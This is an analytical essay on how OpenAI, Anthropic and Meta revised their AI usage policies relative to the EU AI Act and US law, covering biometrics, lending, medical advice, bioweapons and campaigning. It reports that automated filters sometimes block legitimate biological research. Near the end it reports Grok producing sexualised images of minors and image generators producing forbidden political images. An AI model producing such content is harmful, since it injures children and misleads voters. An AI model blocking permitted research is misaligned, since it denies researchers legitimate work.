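| Live biometric identification in public | Use by law enforcement, with some exceptions | Use by anyone |

Three of OpenAI's five clauses go further than the Act. For example, OpenAI's policy would bar a stadium in Texas or Paris from identifying banned fans at the gate. Article 5 would not bar the Paris stadium from doing this, because its ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, but other European laws might.

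OpenAI also applies these clauses to customers outside Europe, where Article 5 usually has no force. The law may therefore explain why OpenAI wrote them, but it can't fully explain why they still bind the stadium in Texas. OpenAI may find it easier to have one text for everyone, or so few customers may want the forbidden uses that separate regional terms aren't worth writing.

Anthropic's policy of 6 June 2024 banned systems that sort people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. EU lawmakers had just approved the AI Act, which has nearly the same list in Article 5, but that article didn't apply until almost eight months later. Anthropic has kept the clause, changing only "Claude" to "models".

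Anthropic loosened two clauses that had been stricter than the EU AI Act. Its 2024 policy banned all emotion-recognition systems, but it now makes an exception for medical or safety reasons, as Article 5 does. Anthropic also used to ban all scoring of people's trustworthiness or social behaviour, but now bans it only "without notification or their consent". The new clause permits some scoring that Article 5 forbids, since telling people that they are being scored doesn't make harmful social scoring lawful in the EU. Anthropic's general ban on breaking the law covers those cases.

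Article 5 does not support limits on military AI, because the AI Act exempts military, defence and national security uses. The Act therefore gave no legal backing to the restrictions on government work that OpenAI and Google loosened.

### Did Meta delete the same clauses outside Europe?

A company that removed clauses based on Article 5 everywhere except in Europe would come close to running an experiment, since the company and wording would be the same but the law would differ. In May 2026 a newsletter reported that Meta had done almost exactly this.

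On 11 May The Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* reported that Meta had cut the list of forbidden activities in its global AI terms from 14 items to eight. The six removed items, which all followed the wording of Article 5, covered social scoring, predictive policing, scraping of faces, emotion recognition at work or school, biometric sorting and live identification by the police. Meta had also removed a passage that directed users to separate versions for Britain, Brazil and Europe. The Ledger did not yet track those versions, so it could not determine whether they still contained the bans.

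Ten days later, The Ledger's *The Rest* gave a different account, in which Meta had split its AI terms into four regional versions and "imported" six prohibitions from the AI Act into its global acceptable use policy. The six included bans on social scoring, predictive policing and the scraping of faces. If so, Meta moved the bans from one global document to another without dropping anything.

There are reasons to be careful with both accounts. The Ledger's *OpenAI and Meta Global Updates* (2026), which carried the first report, explains that several language models compare and summarise the documents before a person who isn't a lawyer edits the result. It also records that the date on another company's terms had moved back from April 2026 to June 2025. An automated tracker can receive an old copy of a page, or the copy meant for another country, and report the difference as an edit. ConductAtlas,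 a second tracker, can't settle the question because it lists Meta's AI terms but had captured no version of them.

The reported deletion is therefore unconfirmed and should not count as evidence that legal backing keeps rules in place. If The Ledger's later account is right, the case counts against that explanation, because Meta kept bans for customers in countries where Article 5 does not apply. Dated copies of Meta's terms and its acceptable use policy for the rest of the world, from before and after May 2026, would settle whether the deletion happened.

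### Lawful and unlawful uses in the same paragraph

Anthropic's rules on exploitative business practices are a better comparison than Meta's terms because both versions are public. In June 2024 Anthropic banned pyramid schemes, multi-level marketing (in which sellers earn commission on the sales of people they recruit), payday loans that exploit vulnerable people, and abusive debt collection. The current policy names pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection, but no longer mentions multi-level marketing or payday loans.

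Anthropic stopped naming multi-level marketing and payday loans in its policy while continuing to name pyramid schemes in the same part of it. Pyramid schemes are illegal in the United States, but multi-level marketing is usually legal there, and payday loans are legal in many states. A payday lender can now use Claude to write its advertisements if its practices are not predatory.

We would expect this if law protected rules. But it also fits the better-rules explanation. The practices the law forbids tend to be the most harmful, so a company that cared only about harm might have made the same edits.

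OpenAI's rule on professional advice changed in a similar way. Its October 2025 policy forbade providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the launch of ChatGPT Health in January 2026. OpenAI said at the time that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. If only one in a hundred of them wanted advice about their own condition, 2.3 million people a week would be close to a forbidden use.

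Since November 2026 the rule has applied to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. This is closer to the law, which usually forbids people to practise medicine without a licence but lets patients ask questions. The rule no longer covers a patient who asks about a rash, but a start-up that sells automated diagnoses still needs a doctor.

Some bans on lawful conduct lasted. Anthropic's four lines against sexually explicit content are the same in November 2026 as in June 2024. No US law forbids a chatbot from writing erotica for an adult, and competitors sell it. OpenAI still bans real-money gambling, which is legal in many places, and academic dishonesty, which is mostly a matter for schools.

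Anthropic's ban on erotica is the clearest of these cases because demand for erotica is well documented. The ban still doesn't meet the 1% test, because nobody has published an estimate of what Anthropic could earn from erotica. Anthropic's many business customers might also dislike being associated with such content.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Treaties and criminal laws prohibit making biological and chemical weapons, but they don't specify which questions about viruses an AI company's model must refuse. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide what their models refuse.

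OpenAI has kept the wording of its ban on such weapons since October 2025. Anthropic made its ban much more detailed. Its 2024 policy forbade users to produce, modify or design weapons and "dangerous materials", without mentioning biology or chemistry. The current text covers every stage from design to deployment. It also forbids users to modify, design or test biological or chemical agents to adjust how deadly or contagious they are, how long they persist in the environment, or how well they resist detection and medical treatment. Only this detail was new in 2026, although an automated summary by ConductAtlas presents the ban on developing weapons itself as new.

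Some legitimate research resembles the work this clause describes. A laboratory studying how a bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic may have to breed resistant strains and compare them. The clause does not specify whether it covers only work meant to make an agent more dangerous. Software that screens questions automatically has even less information to judge by, since a defensive researcher and an attacker may ask for the same protocol.

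Anthropic tells users in its policy that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they broke the rules. Researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which implies that the filters sometimes stop legitimate work. The policy does not include figures for how often this happens, how many researchers have applied or how many Anthropic has approved. Other rules can also restrict research. OpenAI, for example, bans "unsolicited safety testing", which could apply to an outside biologist testing whether ChatGPT gives dangerous answers.

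So both companies kept a rule that no law specifically requires, and Anthropic extended it even though this somewhat hindered researchers. Legal backing in the narrow sense can't explain these decisions, but fear of liability could, because a company whose model helped cause an epidemic would face ruinous lawsuits and probably harsh new laws. In the earlier inequality, L would be so large that even a tiny probability p could outweigh the lost business.

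The pressure to make models more useful may also be weak here, since most customers never ask about pathogens and a pharmaceutical company that does can seek verification. The verification programme lets Anthropic recover some of the lost business while keeping the ban for everyone else. Military restrictions are harder to preserve this way because the customer who wants the exception is the one the rule was written to restrain.

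### Political campaigning

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and are subject to the same US election laws, but their rules on political campaigns have become less alike.

In June 2024 Anthropic banned users from promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position". It also banned lobbying, including direct communication with officials to influence legislation. Read literally, the lobbying ban prohibited a resident from using Claude to write to the city council about a bus route.

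Anthropic narrowed the ban, effective 15 September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the company had thought a broad ban appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy. Users had told Anthropic that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The new rule prohibited uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved "voter and campaign targeting".

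The Anthropic policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 no longer bans targeting. It still forbids false information about elections, fake statements by candidates, attempts to suppress turnout, and automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. ConductAtlas captured the text on 21 October, so campaigns could read it before the 3 November midterm elections, but it took effect nine days after them.

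The wording of OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and lobbying has not changed since October 2025. OpenAI says on its help page that the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Campaigns may use ChatGPT for internal memos, data analysis and speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use it to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human checks each message first. The limits apply to every user, including volunteers with no formal role in a campaign.

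| Use | Anthropic, June 2024 | Anthropic, September 2025 | Anthropic, November 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a candidate to deliver | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A letter asking an official to oppose a bill | Forbidden | Allowed if honest | Allowed if honest | Forbidden if it counts as lobbying |
| A different truthful message for each of 10,000 voters | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the messages don't hide that AI wrote them | Forbidden |
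| A fake recording of a candidate | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Law can't explain the difference in the third row, since honest campaigning is legal for customers of both companies. It explains more of the fourth row, where fraud law and state laws on election deepfakes cover some of the same conduct. But Anthropic also bans political falsehoods that American law generally protects, so it did not simply reduce its policy to what the law requires.

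The explanation that companies were improving their rules fits Anthropic's first edit well. Users complained that the ban blocked harmless work, and the company removed the part that did so while keeping limits on deception and targeting. The explanation fits the second edit less well, because a year earlier Anthropic had singled out personalised persuasion as a harm. OpenAI still considers it risky enough to ban.

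OpenAI's reason for its ban, that society needs time to adapt, implies that the ban is temporary, though it gives no end date. The company could announce at any time that society has had long enough, and no law would then stop it from selling personalised campaign messages.

### When lawmakers change the law

Legislatures loosen laws too, so legal backing may only delay a rule's removal. In November 2025, less than a year after the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act took effect, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal did not change the Article 5 bans.

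In their early 2026 positions, the European Parliament and the member states both wanted to add a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Lawmakers were willing to delay some of the Act's most expensive duties, but they wanted to make Article 5 stricter.

This is some evidence that outright bans last longer than the rest of a law, although it covers less than two years. A duty to document and test high-risk systems costs thousands of companies money, so many of them lobby against it, but few will publicly oppose a ban on harmful social scoring.

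Law also changes more slowly and more openly than company policy. OpenAI could delete its military ban without an announcement, but the Commission had to publish its proposal and then persuade two other institutions, which gave opponents months to object. US executive orders give much less protection, because a new president can rescind them on their first day in office.

### Rules on paper and rules that work

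A ban backed by law can stay in a company's policy while its product keeps producing what the ban forbids. In November 2025, xAI's terms prohibited endangering children. Weeks later, Grok began to produce sexualised images of minors. Davidson and colleagues noted in January 2026 that little had been done to stop this, although xAI had said it would suspend users who made such images.

Deceptive political images are another example, because OpenAI bans both deceit and election interference. OpenAI's own figure of 0.35% was the lowest of the failure rates given earlier for its current image generator, far below NewsGuard's. Even at that rate, if people made a million attempts in a week, they would get 3,500 forbidden pictures.

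Companies have the least control over models that people can download. Meta can forbid people in the Llama licence from using the model to exploit children, but it can't see what a user does with a copy on a private computer, so the police have to detect violations.
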